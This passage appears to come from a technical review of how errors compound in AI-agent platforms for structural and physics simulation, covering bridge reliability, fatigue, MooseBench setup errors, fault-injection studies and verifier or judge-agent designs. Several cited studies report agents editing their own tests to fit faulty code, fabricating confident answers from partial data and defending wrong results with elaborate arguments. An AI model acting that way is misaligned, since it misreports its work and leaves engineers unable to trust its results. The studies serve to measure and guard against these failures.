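| None | 2.77 | 8 years |
| Readings 5% too low | 2.91 | 12 years |
| Heaviest 10% of load events missing | 3.02 | 15 years |
| Readings drift down by 2% a year for five years | 3.05 | 16 years |
| All three | 3.45 | 28 years |

The 5% bias changes β by only 0.14 but lengthens the forecast life by half, because the forecast depends on the difference between β and the 2.5 threshold, which is only 0.27 to begin with. With all three errors, the apparent failure probability is about a tenth of the true one. Adama and colleagues caution that the ranking of the errors by severity depends on the values they chose. Errors can also make the bridge look less safe than it is, as when a sensor drifts upwards, and the owner then pays for repairs too early.

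The missing load events are probably the hardest of the three to guard against. A sensor or its wireless link may be most likely to fail under the heaviest loads, which have the most influence on β. A record that is 90% complete can therefore lack most of the data needed for the reliability calculation.

### What a stress error does to fatigue damage

Each time a lorry crosses a bridge, the stress in a steel detail rises and falls. Under the usual fatigue rule, each of these cycles uses up a fraction of the steel's life proportional to S^m, where S is the stress range (the difference between the highest and lowest stress) and m is the slope of the *S-N curve*. The curve shows how many cycles a detail survives at each stress range. Typical design curves for steel have a slope of 3 for larger stress ranges and 5 for smaller ones.

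If the true stress range is 10% above the calculated one, the true damage is 1.1³ = 1.33 times the calculated damage for a slope of 3, and 1.1⁵ = 1.61 times for a slope of 5. A detail with a calculated life of 100 years would last about 75 years with a slope of 3 and 62 with a slope of 5. The first-order formula gives damage increases of only 30% and 50%, because it treats damage as rising linearly with stress range.

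Errors that look acceptable in separate tools can be serious once they reach the fatigue calculation. Suppose the weigh-in-motion system reads 5% low, and the stress calculation underestimates the stress from any given weight by 5%. The true stress range is then 1/(0.95 × 0.95) = 1.108 times the reported one. The true damage is 36% higher than reported for a slope of 3, or 67% higher for a slope of 5.

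Random errors don't average out here either. Suppose the calculated stress ranges are right on average but scatter around the true values with a standard deviation of 10%. The overestimates add more damage than the underestimates take away, so the total damage is about 3% too high for a slope of 3 and 10% too high for a slope of 5. This error is on the safe side, but more traffic data wouldn't remove it.

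### Why a chain is weaker than its parts

Engineers often care less about the exact error than about whether each step was good enough for the job. Suppose the planner sets up 95% of requests correctly, roughly the "operational accuracy" that Bao and colleagues report, and that a request needs four tools, each adequate 90% of the time. The 90% is an assumption for illustration. If the failures are independent and any one of them spoils the answer, the chance of a good answer is

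0.95 × 0.9⁴ = 0.62.

So a platform whose parts all work at least 90% of the time gives a bad answer to more than a third of such requests. Even with a perfect planner, each of the four tools would have to be adequate 98.7% of the time for the chain to succeed 95% of the time.

The true figure could be from 55% to 90%, depending on how the failures overlap. If no two parts ever fail on the same request, the failure rates add up to 45%. If all the failures fall on the same difficult requests, the chain fails only as often as its worst tool, 10% of the time. Such overlap seems likely, since a week of bad sensor data affects every tool that uses it. It raises the share of good answers above 62%, but makes the bad ones harder to spot, because the other tools are wrong at the same time and can't serve as a check.

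### Shared causes and cancelling errors

Two tools can also agree because they share an input. SHM-Agents, for example, fits its measured mode-shape curves with reference to the finite-element model. If a future updating tool compared those curves with the same model, the curves and the model would partly match even if the model were wrong.

One test shows how much error a shared cause can hide. In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, Wilke (2026) gave a team of language-model agents a single picture of a steel shelf bracket held against a wall, with no measurements. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. They estimated the dimensions, guessed the material and the load, built a finite-element model with 171,504 nodes, ran seven analyses and wrote a report. The job took 22 minutes and cost about $1. Wilke then measured the real bracket.

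The agents had given every dimension a margin of ±15%, and five of the ten dimensions fell outside it. They estimated that the arms were 125 mm long when they were 150 mm, that the steel was 2.5 mm thick when it was 3.0 mm, and that the holes were 5 mm across when they were 6 mm. All three estimates were a sixth too low, which suggests that the agents misjudged the scale of the picture, though that can't be the whole explanation because they got the width and the inner bend radius exactly right. They also placed one hole 25 mm from the edge when it was 12.5 mm away.

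Wilke did not rerun the finite-element analysis with the measured sizes, but the paper's beam formulas show roughly what would change. In the table, L is the arm length and t is the thickness.

| Quantity | Proportional to | Agents' sizes | Measured sizes | Agents' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket's mass | L × t | 118 g | 170 g | 31% too low |
| Bending stress | L/t² | 480 MPa | 400 MPa | 20% too high |
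| Tip deflection | L³/t³ | 7.5 mm | 7.5 mm | None |

The same two mistakes add up in the mass and partly cancel in the stress. They cancel completely in the deflection because L/t is 50 with either set of sizes. The bracket fails with both sets because its stress exceeds the 133 MPa the agents allowed.

An engineer who saw only the deflection would have no sign that anything was wrong, and correcting only one of the mistakes would make the results worse. Suppose the engineer measured the thickness but left the arm length at 125 mm. The calculated deflection would fall to 4.3 mm, 42% too low. The calculated stress would fall to 333 MPa, turning a safe overestimate into an unsafe underestimate. Results can also get worse when a platform's owner replaces a tool with a more accurate version, if the old tool's error had been cancelling another.

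In one check of their own work, the bracket agents compared the finite-element stress at the bend with a hand calculation of 480 MPa and found the two consistent. Both calculations used the same wrong dimensions, so the agreement was evidence that the solver worked but not that the stress was right. Three methods of estimating the dimensions had also agreed to within 25%, but all three started from the same photograph.

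In this case, guesses about the dimensions mattered less than assumptions about how the screws hold the bracket and where the load sits on the arm. Differences in those assumptions caused most of the variation in the finite-element deflection, which ranged from 6.59 to 33.75 mm across the seven analyses. Neither the screws' hold nor the load's position can be determined from the photograph or with a ruler.

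### When a repair removes the evidence of damage

Two tools can also produce a wrong result together when each works as its designers intended. If a sensor-fault detector mistakes a real change in the bridge for bad data and the repair algorithm overwrites that data, every later tool analyses data that makes the bridge look healthy. This sequence is an inference from how the tools work, not a documented case, but there is some evidence that each step is plausible.

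Damage and sensor faults can look alike. *Machine Learning-Assisted Improved Anomaly Detection for Structural Health Monitoring* includes slow trends and drift among the anomalies in data from a long-span cable bridge, and lists a sudden jump as another pattern that sensors can register. Adama and colleagues point out that concrete slowly shortening under load also produces a trend much like drift. Corroding steel can do the same. *Monitoring data of the openLAB research bridge* (Jansen, Herbers and colleagues, 2025) states that reliably telling sensor faults from structural damage "remains challenging".

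Real damage can first appear as a sudden jump in the readings from the sensors closest to it. This happened on the Vänersborg Bridge, a century-old railway bridge in Sweden that lifts to let ships through. During an opening late on 9 March 2023, the reading from one strain gauge jumped. The monitoring software raised an alarm, and an emergency inspection found a large crack close to that gauge and its neighbour. The software handled this case correctly, so it isn't an example of a repair hiding damage. Leander, Nyman and colleagues (2023) published the sensor records in *Dataset for damage detection retrieved from a monitored bridge*.

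Some monitoring systems remove such jumps before they look for damage. The workflow in *Performance Evaluation of Structural Health Monitoring Anomaly Data Processing Algorithms* fills in missing values, corrects jumps and drift, and reduces noise. It then separates the effects of temperature and traffic and searches the traffic data for anomalies. SHM-Agents also repairs its data before modal identification. In the full chain that Bao and colleagues plan, data repaired to look normal would give the old frequencies, which would leave the finite-element model, and therefore β, unchanged. An engineer would see three results that agreed, but all three would be calculated from data that the repair tool had filled in.

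How much evidence the repair would destroy depends on the damage. A permanent change would still appear in later data, unless the detector kept flagging those data too. A large loss of stiffness would shift the frequencies of the whole bridge, so repairing one of the eleven accelerometer channels wouldn't hide it. Local cracks are more worrying because they may barely affect the overall frequencies. Most of the evidence then comes from the nearest sensor, which looks broken because its readings differ from all the others.

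Making the fault detector less sensitive would preserve more of this evidence, but it would also let more bad data through.

Another option is to look for faults and damage together. *Dependable Structural Health Monitoring Using Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015) proposes using the statistical information that sensors share to decide whether one is faulty, then reconstructing its signal in a way meant to preserve signs of damage. Comparing sensors could help in cases like Vänersborg, where an accelerometer reacted at the same instant as the strain gauge, which a fault in the gauge alone would not explain. A platform could also run its damage detector on both the raw and the repaired data, although broken sensors would then cause more false alarms.

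## Errors the planner makes when it sets up a calculation

Even with accurate tools and sound data, the reported number can be wrong if the planner gives the solver the wrong problem, which the solver then solves correctly.

A steel beam of length L rests on a simple support at each end and carries a uniform load w per metre. Its midspan deflection is 5wL⁴/(384EI), where E is the stiffness of the steel and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. If the planner models both ends as clamped, so that they can't rotate, the calculated deflection is wL⁴/(384EI). That is a fifth of the true value, and the calculated bending moment at midspan is a third of the true one. As with the rusted bearing described earlier, refining the mesh doesn't reveal the mistake. The hand check of shear that would have exposed the error at Sleipner doesn't reveal it either, because each support carries wL/2 in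 both models.

The supplier of the solver has nothing to fix in such a case. The fault lies with the planner, though the engineer shares it if the request didn't say how the beam was supported. The same applies when the planner uses the wrong loads, units, materials or equations.

Whether anybody notices a mistake depends partly on its size. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a platform that simulates atoms in small time steps. If the user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds and the planner uses 1, the calculation is slower but still valid. With steps of 3 femtoseconds, it finishes and gives plausible but wrong results, and with steps of 10 it crashes. The output from the 3-femtosecond run contains no sign of the error, so somebody has to read the script to find it.

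Errors in engineering units are similar. If the planner mistakes newtons for kilonewtons, the result is wrong by a factor of 1,000 and looks absurd. If it reads metric tonnes as US short tons, the calculated load is 9% too low, which is hard to notice in the result. The true load is then about 10% higher than the calculated one, and an error of that size multiplied the failure probability by six in the earlier reliability example.

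### How often the planner describes the wrong problem

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models make setup errors. Its benchmark, MooseBench, contains 220 simulation requests from seven areas of physics, each with an expert-written input file for MOOSE, a widely used open-source finite-element program. An input file lists the equation terms, boundary conditions, materials and solver settings.

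Each model wrote one input file per request, and some models first had to write down the specification they meant to follow. Song and colleagues checked which files ran and compared the ones that ran with the expert's specification.

| Model | Wrote a specification first | Files that ran | Ran but broke the expert specification | Ran and passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 |
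| GPT-5.4 | No | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 132 | 75 (57%) | 39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | 143 | 97 (68%) | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | 133 | 40 (30%) | 75 |

In the first three rows, 41–60% of the files that ran described the wrong problem. The most common mistakes were wrong coefficients (such as a material's conductivity) and wrong boundary conditions. Writing a specification first barely changed GPT-5.4's error rate. The newer GPT-6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.4, but GPT-6.1 Terra did much better than both.

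An output can break the specification without changing the answer much, so Song and colleagues also compared solutions on 98 of the requests. Of the 63 comparable outputs that broke the specification, 56 differed from the expert's solution by more than 1%, compared with 6 of the 48 that passed every check. The median error among the faulty outputs was 1.93, on a scale where an answer of zero everywhere would score 1, so most of these errors were far too large to be caused by a coarse mesh.

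These rates probably overstate how often a careful platform would fail, because the OpenAI models ran with reasoning switched off and no model could revise its file before this check. But a platform that accepts any file that runs would have accepted all of these errors.

### Checking the equations in the input file

The verifier that found these errors doesn't run the simulation or ask a language model for an opinion. It works because each object in a MOOSE input file adds a known term to the equations. For example, an engineer might want the temperature T inside a bridge pier while its concrete sets and gives off heat. The equation is

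ρc ∂T/∂t − ∇·(k∇T) = q.

The first term is the heat the concrete stores, where ρ is density and c is heat capacity. The second is conduction, where k is conductivity, and the third, q, is the heat released as the concrete sets. In MOOSE, a separate object supplies each term. If the planner leaves out the object for q, the program still runs and calculates a smooth temperature field for concrete that gives off no heat. If the planner omits cooling at the surface, MOOSE treats the surface as perfectly insulated and gives no error message.

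The verifier looks up each object in a table and rebuilds the equation, including its coefficients and the region where each term applies. It does the same for the boundary and starting conditions. It then rewrites both descriptions in a standard form, so that splitting one term into two makes no difference, and compares them item by item, marking each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. An object missing from the table makes the result unresolved, so the verifier never passes a file it can't fully read.

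Song and colleagues tested the verifier by altering the expert files. It accepted all 962 rewrites that left the physics unchanged. It flagged 1,286 of the 1,313 changes to the physics and did not accept the other 27. The verifier doesn't check whether the mesh is fine enough, and it can flag a correct file that uses a different system of units.

Obtaining the specification is the harder problem, since outside a benchmark there is no expert file to compare with. Song and colleagues had each model extract a specification from the request, then gave the model the verifier's report and one chance to repair its input file. For GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna, this worked worse than telling the model to check its own file. The models had sometimes misread the request when extracting the specification but written the correct value in the file. The verifier reported the mismatch, and the model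 changed the correct value to the wrong one. This happened in 28 of the 35 cases in which the report made GPT-5.4 mini's file worse.

Song and colleagues then corrected the specifications in three steps. The verifier's report became more useful at each step, and once they had fixed every error they could, it beat the self-check for all three models. An engineer would therefore benefit from confirming the specification before the planner uses it, which is much less work than reading the whole input file.

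### When the planner writes the program itself

Some planners, including the one in SHM-Agents, also write calculation code, and any mistake in that code is the planner's. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* tests this ability in 15 models, each of which attempted 17 finite-element tasks five times. The tasks range from meshing a circle to calculating how steel behaves once it has stretched permanently. The instructions spell out the calculation, so the study mostly measures whether a model can implement a given setup rather than choose one.

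Claude Fable 5.1 had the best single-pass score, the 87.1% mentioned earlier, writing each program in one response without running it. The tasks varied widely in difficulty. Fourteen of the 15 models solved one of the meshing tasks every time, but all the models together succeeded in 4 of 75 attempts at a task about the formulas inside a plate element.

The study also measures consistency. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass³ is the chance that all three do. Suppose a model solves a task in three of its five attempts. Any three of the five attempts include at least one success, because only two failed, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten possible sets of three contains no failures, so Pass³ is 10%.

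Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5% on Pass@3 and 77.1% on Pass³ when it could run and revise its code. Pass@3 is relevant to someone who can tell which of three answers is correct, but Pass³ matters more to an engineer who sends a platform similar requests every week and relies on each answer.

Agents that could run their code tested it before submitting it, yet 249 of their submitted programs were wrong. In 28.5% of these cases, the tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the code. For example, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results. Its code passed its own tests but failed four of the five independent checks. In 12% of cases, the agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code. More often, the tests covered too few situations (73.1%) or checked only general properties such as symmetry (70.3%). The percentages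 are approximate because language models sorted the failures, and the three initial judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249.

Having a second model test the code seems to help. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it without seeing the source. Together they reached a Pass³ of 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable in single-pass attempts. Some of that gain may have come from running and revising the code, which neither model could do in a single pass.

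### Why some benchmarks show scores above 90%

Studies of simpler structural problems report much better results. In *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, on eight beam problems. They moved the load along each beam and ran every position 500 times. When the model calculated the support forces itself, its success rate in the hardest cases was below 10%. When it wrote a script for OpenSees, an established solver, more than 99% of its answers were correct.

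Each of the eight beams is 10 metres long with two supports and one or two loads, and a student could find the support forces by hand. The prompt also included a complete worked example. When Liu and colleagues removed the example, the success rate on three further beam problems fell from almost 100% to zero.

The remaining errors could still be dangerous. Some of the beams have a pinned support at the left end, a roller in the middle and a free right end. The model occasionally added a roller at the free end. With a 10 kN load at that end, the middle support should carry 20 kN and the left support should hold the beam down with 10 kN. With the added roller, the calculated forces at both supports are zero, so an engineer who trusted the result wouldn't provide anything to hold the beam down.

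Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, then tested their platform on 20 building frames with three or five bays and up to five storeys. In ten attempts at each frame, it succeeded every time on 18 frames and nine times on the other two. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* extends the approach to three structural analysis programs, with scores of 90–100% on every frame.

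The frames differ in shape, but all have fixed bases, the same pattern of loads and linear elastic materials. The platform uses a text template to find each piece of information. Language models work out the nodes and members by following rules that experts wrote for five types of construction step, and ordinary code checks for duplicates and loose connections. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the platform can't handle diagonal bracing, cantilevers, earthquake loads or nonlinear behaviour. Its average accuracy was 99% with the intended pair of language models, but between 69% and 90% with a single model for every task.

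MooseBench leaves many more decisions to the model than the frame studies do. Its requests describe the equations and conditions in technical language but don't name any MOOSE objects, so the model has to choose and configure the objects itself. Small chances of error compound across these decisions, as they do in a chain of tools. A model that gets each decision right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 50 of 50 decisions right only 61% of the time. The frame studies keep most decisions fixed, so their scores are good evidence of how a model would perform on a platform that accepts only such frames, but little evidence of how it would set up a cable-stayed bridge.

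### Giving ordinary code the decisions that language models get wrong

One response is to let the language model interpret the request and have conventional code do whatever follows from fixed rules. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) tried this with GEOS, a program that simulates underground carbon dioxide storage. In their platform, the language model extracts the requested values, writes parts of the input file that no rule covers and suggests repairs. Conventional code converts units, sizes the mesh, assigns materials to regions, and calculates the starting pressures and well settings. It then checks the input and the result against the request.

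They added these features one at a time and ran 20 attempts with each version. To be accepted, a simulation had to finish, pass the physics checks and match the request.

| Version | Valid input files | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation and examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With automatic correction of the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
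| With starting state and well settings calculated by code | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With documentation, the model could write files that GEOS could read, but the physical values in them were still wrong. Acceptance rose only after ordinary code calculated those values.

Physics checks alone would have missed some of the errors. One user requested injection of 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then none until day 3,650. The language model's files used 5 or 10 kg per second and didn't stop on time. If injection continued at those rates to the end, the simulation stored 6.25 or 12.5 times the requested amount. The simulation still passed the mass-balance check because the stored gas matched the gas injected, so only a comparison with the request could reveal the error.

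Repairs to input files also need limits. During development, a language model rewrote a whole input file to remove some warnings and, in the process, deleted the instruction that started the solver. The final platform lets the model change only a small part of a supplied file, and code then checks that the rest still works.

The perfect score comes from two test problems that Taverniers and colleagues also used while developing the rules, so new problems would probably be harder. A wrong fixed rule affects every calculation that uses it, whereas a language model may make a mistake in one run and not the next. But an engineer can inspect the rule, correct it once and find out who wrote it.

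### Results that look right to the wrong reader

Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, use the term *false summit* for a simulation that runs properly and looks plausible but contains wrong physics that the user doesn't know enough about the subject to notice. Their evidence comes from one researcher, trained in electrical engineering, who had never used MOOSE. The researcher used GPT and Claude models to help simulate graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, growing on copper in a hot tube.

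The gas in the tube expands about fourfold as it heats up, so the equation for the flow of methane has to include the changing density. Both assistants chose an equation that left it out. The simulated methane then ran low near the copper, and after an attempted workaround its concentration in the heated zone fell by 73%. Growing graphene uses up methane, so the drop looked like a result of the reactions. Switching off the reactions would expose the error, because the methane should then stay almost constant.

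In a later version, the graphene covered the copper in half a second, about 200 times too fast. When the researcher questioned this, Claude defended the result with increasingly elaborate arguments about reaction speeds. The actual causes included an inverted formula for the gas density.

A simpler mistake lasted even longer. GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45, and nobody noticed for 13 prompts because the check at that stage covered only the shape of the flow. The correct speed can be worked out by hand. About 1,750 cubic centimetres of gas enter each second through an opening of 5.07 square centimetres, which gives 345 centimetres per second, or 3.45 metres per second.

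One person's work on one problem can't show how common false summits are, but they are a particular concern for platforms that let non-specialists run structural calculations. Geng and colleagues asked three architecture students to describe frames in their own words, and the platform analysed all three correctly in each of ten attempts. That is encouraging, but students who had studied only introductory mechanics might not have noticed a wrong answer.

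Chiang and He recommend building a model in stages and setting a numerical test for each stage in advance, based on a hand calculation or published data rather than the assistant's explanation. The test must be able to catch the likely mistake. For the beam with wrongly clamped ends, adding up the support forces would not reveal the mistake, but comparing the deflection with the textbook formula would show that it was only a fifth of the correct value.

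## Whether the planner notices a wrong result

A planner that checked odd results could stop some errors before they reached the user. In SHM-Agents, the Allocate node has this job. When a tool returns an error, the node rewrites the command if a different one might fix the error, and otherwise reports the problem to the user. If there is no error, the next step begins. Bao and colleagues present this loop as a way to keep execution errors from crashing the program.

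In the published procedure, only an execution error leads to a new command. If the weigh-in-motion sensors read 10% low, the load tool would still generate half an hour of traffic in the expected format, and the fatigue calculation would go ahead. The Allocate node would be unlikely to detect the error, because the tool's message in the fatigue example omits vehicle weights and gives only the duration of the traffic and the name of the variable that stores it.

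Bao and colleagues write that the node "evaluates the result", so GPT-4o might flag an absurd value, such as a negative frequency. But they give no rule for what it should flag, and none of their ten examples includes a retry.

### Tests with deliberately broken tools

Researchers can measure how often language models notice such errors by making a tool fail on purpose and recording what happens next, a method called *fault injection*. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Tools Fail*. They gave five models 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a wrong answer from a calculator. The wrong answers had one digit changed, digits added or removed, or the sign flipped. The models often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it. In most cases they did far worse than with no calculator.

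Whether a model rejected a wrong answer depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the numerical error. This is worrying for engineering because a stress of 175 MPa in place of 195 MPa differs by one digit but is 10% too low.

Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, the model behind SHM-Agents, on two tools from a simulated household robot. One was an object detector, a trained neural network like most of the SHM-Agents tools. GPT-4o received the picture and had to accept or reject the detector's output. Its best F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 69 out of 100.

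Agents that carry out longer tasks have a similar weakness. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on tasks such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel. In most trials, one tool call either failed or returned a plausible wrong value. Calls failed because they timed out, the tool had disappeared or a parameter had been renamed. The wrong values included numbers shifted by 20% to 60% and lists missing an item.

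The agents reported a problem for 91.3% of the explicit errors, but for only 58.8% of the wrong values. They also reported a problem for 26.8% of the calls that had worked properly, so some of the 58.8% was probably luck. If they would have reported a problem for 26.8% of the wrong values anyway, the wrong value itself prompted the report in only (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the remaining cases. Values that are off by 5% or 10%, which can have large effects on β and fatigue life, would presumably be even harder to notice.

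The wrong values had little effect on whether Kraishan's agents left the files or bookings in the right state. An agent that reads a wrong number may take the right actions and still report the wrong number to the user. The finding therefore offers little reassurance for an engineering platform, where the user usually wants the number itself.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) examined the final answers four models gave on 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. They scheduled a fault in each of 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of those runs ended in a confident wrong answer.

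The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of model. When the operating system refused access to a file, 78% of runs ended with an honest failure, such as a report that the data were unavailable. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38% ended in a confident wrong answer. In one run, an agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported $32,000 as the revenue "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750. The 38% is probably an underestimate, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for instance when the table had only one row.

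Kaynar and colleagues checked that the data themselves caused these errors by changing only what the faulty call returned. Partial data led to confident wrong answers in 35% of runs, compared with 16% when the call returned a message that the data were unavailable.

Traffic records that have lost their heaviest vehicles, as in the earlier girder example, are partial data of this kind.

### Whether reasoning and warnings help

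The three studies seem to disagree about two obvious remedies, which are letting the model reason before it acts and warning it about errors.

| Study | Models | Effect of reasoning | Effect of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+, Gemini 1.5 | All five corrected more wrong answers, but three became worse at telling right from wrong answers | All five corrected more wrong answers when they also reasoned |
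| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without extended reasoning | Reasoning versions noticed fewer faults, by 9.3 percentage points | None measurable (Claude only) |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Removing it raised confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 25.6% | Confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, but not with partial data |

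The results on reasoning may be compatible, because a little reasoning may help a lot and more of it may add nothing. Kaynar and colleagues compared each model with a version of itself that wrote no reasoning, while Kraishan compared models that reason at length with versions that could still write a few words between tool calls.

Kraishan also judged noticing by what the agent wrote, so an agent that spotted a fault and worked around it without comment counted as missing it. The reasoning versions did change their next action more often, by 10.4 points, which fits this explanation. The 9.3-point gap covers all four kinds of fault, not just wrong values, and was clearest in the Qwen pair.

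Warnings seem to help most when the model can find the right answer itself. Sun and colleagues told their models that the calculator could be wrong, and GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81% on sums that were easy enough for a model to redo. Kraishan's instruction to check every result came in the middle of a longer task, and detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent a value. This worked when an error message showed that data were missing, but with partial data the share of confident wrong answers rose from 38% to 40%. A planner on a bridge platform is usually in a similar position, since it can't work out β itself and has no sign that any data are missing.

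Newer models may do better, because most of the models in these studies are small or old. DeepSeek-V4, from the same family as the model behind BOMMA, gave confident wrong answers in only 5.5% of runs, but the rate was 27% with partial data.

### Judging whether a physics solver is correct

Files, databases and calculators differ greatly from finite-element analysis. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) report the test closest to engineering. They collected 32 short Python programs that simulate heat, waves and fluid flow, and made a faulty version of each by flipping a sign, adding a false term or disabling a step. The faulty programs still ran. Models had to decide whether each program was physically valid, first by reading the code and then by running experiments on it.

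Gemini 3.7 Flash, on its high reasoning setting, was right 93% of the time from reading alone, and experiments added 1.9 points. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash, running without reasoning, gained 9.3 points from experiments. But comments copied from unrelated programs misled it so often that it accepted only 25% of the valid programs, even after running them.

Some correct verdicts were based on a wrong diagnosis. When Gemini 2.5 rejected a faulty program with reasoning on, its explanation missed every real defect 31% of the time. For example, it might correctly report that a solution blew up but attribute the problem to a line that was correct. A planner that did this would then repair the wrong part of the calculation. Gemini 3.7 identified at least one real defect every time.

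In the most instructive failure, Gemini 3.7 missed a false forcing term that added energy to a wave simulation. It then ran a numerical test, found that the results matched the values it expected, and declared the program valid. The test couldn't expose the mistake because it examined only behaviour that the faulty program had produced and didn't target the false term. The bracket agents' hand calculation had the same weakness.

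False alarms are a problem too. In a separate test, Berman and colleagues showed eight open models a program, its equations, a description in words and its output, and asked whether all four matched. The models reported a mismatch in 63% of cases where the program was faulty, but also in 47% of cases where everything matched. An engineer who received warnings about nearly half of all correct results would probably start to ignore the warnings.

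Even the 93% may not carry over to a bridge platform. The programs averaged 58 lines, and the models could read all of the code, whereas the source code of a commercial solver is normally secret. Many of the planted faults also made the solution grow without limit or oscillate, which a stiffness that is 10% too high does not do.

### Checks in ordinary code

Testing the result with ordinary code is more dependable. Kaynar and colleagues found this when they built a *Monitor*, a second, stronger language model that supervises the first. An early version simply judged whether the final answer was made up. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

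In the final version of the Monitor, code makes most of the decision about whether to veto an answer. It looks for the answer's main numbers in the tools' outputs and, if the answer is a total, an average or a count, recalculates it from the retrieved rows. The language model checks only whether the answer addresses the question. After a veto, the agent gets one chance to revise. With the Monitor, the share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and the share of confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

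The Monitor helped much less with partial data, where confident wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Its step-by-step supervision starts after an error message, and partial data don't produce one. The recalculation doesn't help either, because a total calculated from half the rows is correct for those rows.

Code could catch some partial data by comparing the number of readings with the number expected. Each accelerometer in the SHM-Agents example takes 50 readings a second, so half an hour of data from all eleven should contain 50 × 1,800 × 11 = 990,000 readings, and a file with fewer is incomplete. This wouldn't work for the traffic records, since nobody knows in advance how many lorries will cross.

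Physical laws provide stronger tests, because every correct solution must satisfy them and the code can check them without having the correct answer. For example, equilibrium requires the total upward force at a bridge's supports to rise by the weight of a lorry that stops on it. A 40-tonne lorry weighs about 392 kilonewtons (kN), but if the planner has misread tonnes as US short tons, the force will rise by only 356 kN. To detect this error, the code must calculate the lorry's weight from the original record. If it uses the converted load, both figures will be 356 kN and the test will pass despite the error.

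Conservation laws provide similar checks. Heat that enters a concrete pier must either stay there or leave, and a vibrating bridge can't gain energy after the traffic has gone. A test using the right energy balance could have exposed the false forcing term that Gemini 3.7 missed. Code can also run the convergence test described earlier, repeating a calculation on finer meshes to estimate the discretisation error.

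### Platforms that test their own results

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) automates such tests. One agent turns a request into a written specification, a second writes and runs the solver, and a Judge Agent checks the work. Before the run, the Judge checks whether the units agree, the boundary conditions are complete, the problem has a single stable solution and the numerical method will converge. After the run, it tests the result against conservation laws, symmetry and physical limits, for example by looking for negative values of a quantity that can't be negative.

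Yang counted the silent errors in 134 cases.

| Version | Silent errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No Judge | 56 | 42% |
| Checks before the run only | 8 | 6% |
| Checks before and after the run | 2 | 1.5% |

Both remaining failures occurred on problems with more than one valid solution. One involved buckling, where a straight column compressed past a critical value can bow to either side, and a tiny imperfection decides which. The Judge had no way to tell that the solver had followed the wrong solution branch. This matters for bridges, which often contain slender steel members in compression.

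The 134 cases include 12 that Yang used to design the checks and 50 written to break the system. The best evidence comes from the other 72, which 12 outside scientists submitted from their own research. The platform solved 64 of these (89%), compared with 53% without the Judge. It refused five, ran out of memory on two and gave one wrong answer. Yang works for the company developing the platform, although an independent coordinator managed these 72 tasks.

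The Judge's error estimates also assume that the specification, which a language model writes, is correct. The model wrote the wrong equations for four of 20 requests designed to confuse it. Yang reports in one place that the Judge caught all four, and in another that it catches 75%. These cases had mismatched units or impossible parameters, which are easier to catch than a plausible wrong value.

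In AutoMOOSE, a platform that runs MOOSE simulations of metals, the Reviewer checks whether a simulation finished and the Skeptic checks whether the result is believable. Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *AutoMOOSE*, tested the platform mainly on grain growth, the process by which the small crystals in a hot metal merge into fewer, larger ones. The Skeptic rejects a run if the number of grains rises or if the growth doesn't follow the expected law closely enough. In a second test, on an iron-chromium alloy, the Skeptic required the total amount of chromium to stay constant to within 0.001% and the energy to fall.

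AutoMOOSE wrote readable input files for all 25 grain-growth tasks, completed 19 with the expected growth, and produced 15 results that passed every test. By examining the failures, Manna and colleagues found that the platform had filled in placeholder material constants instead of the values for copper in one type of model.

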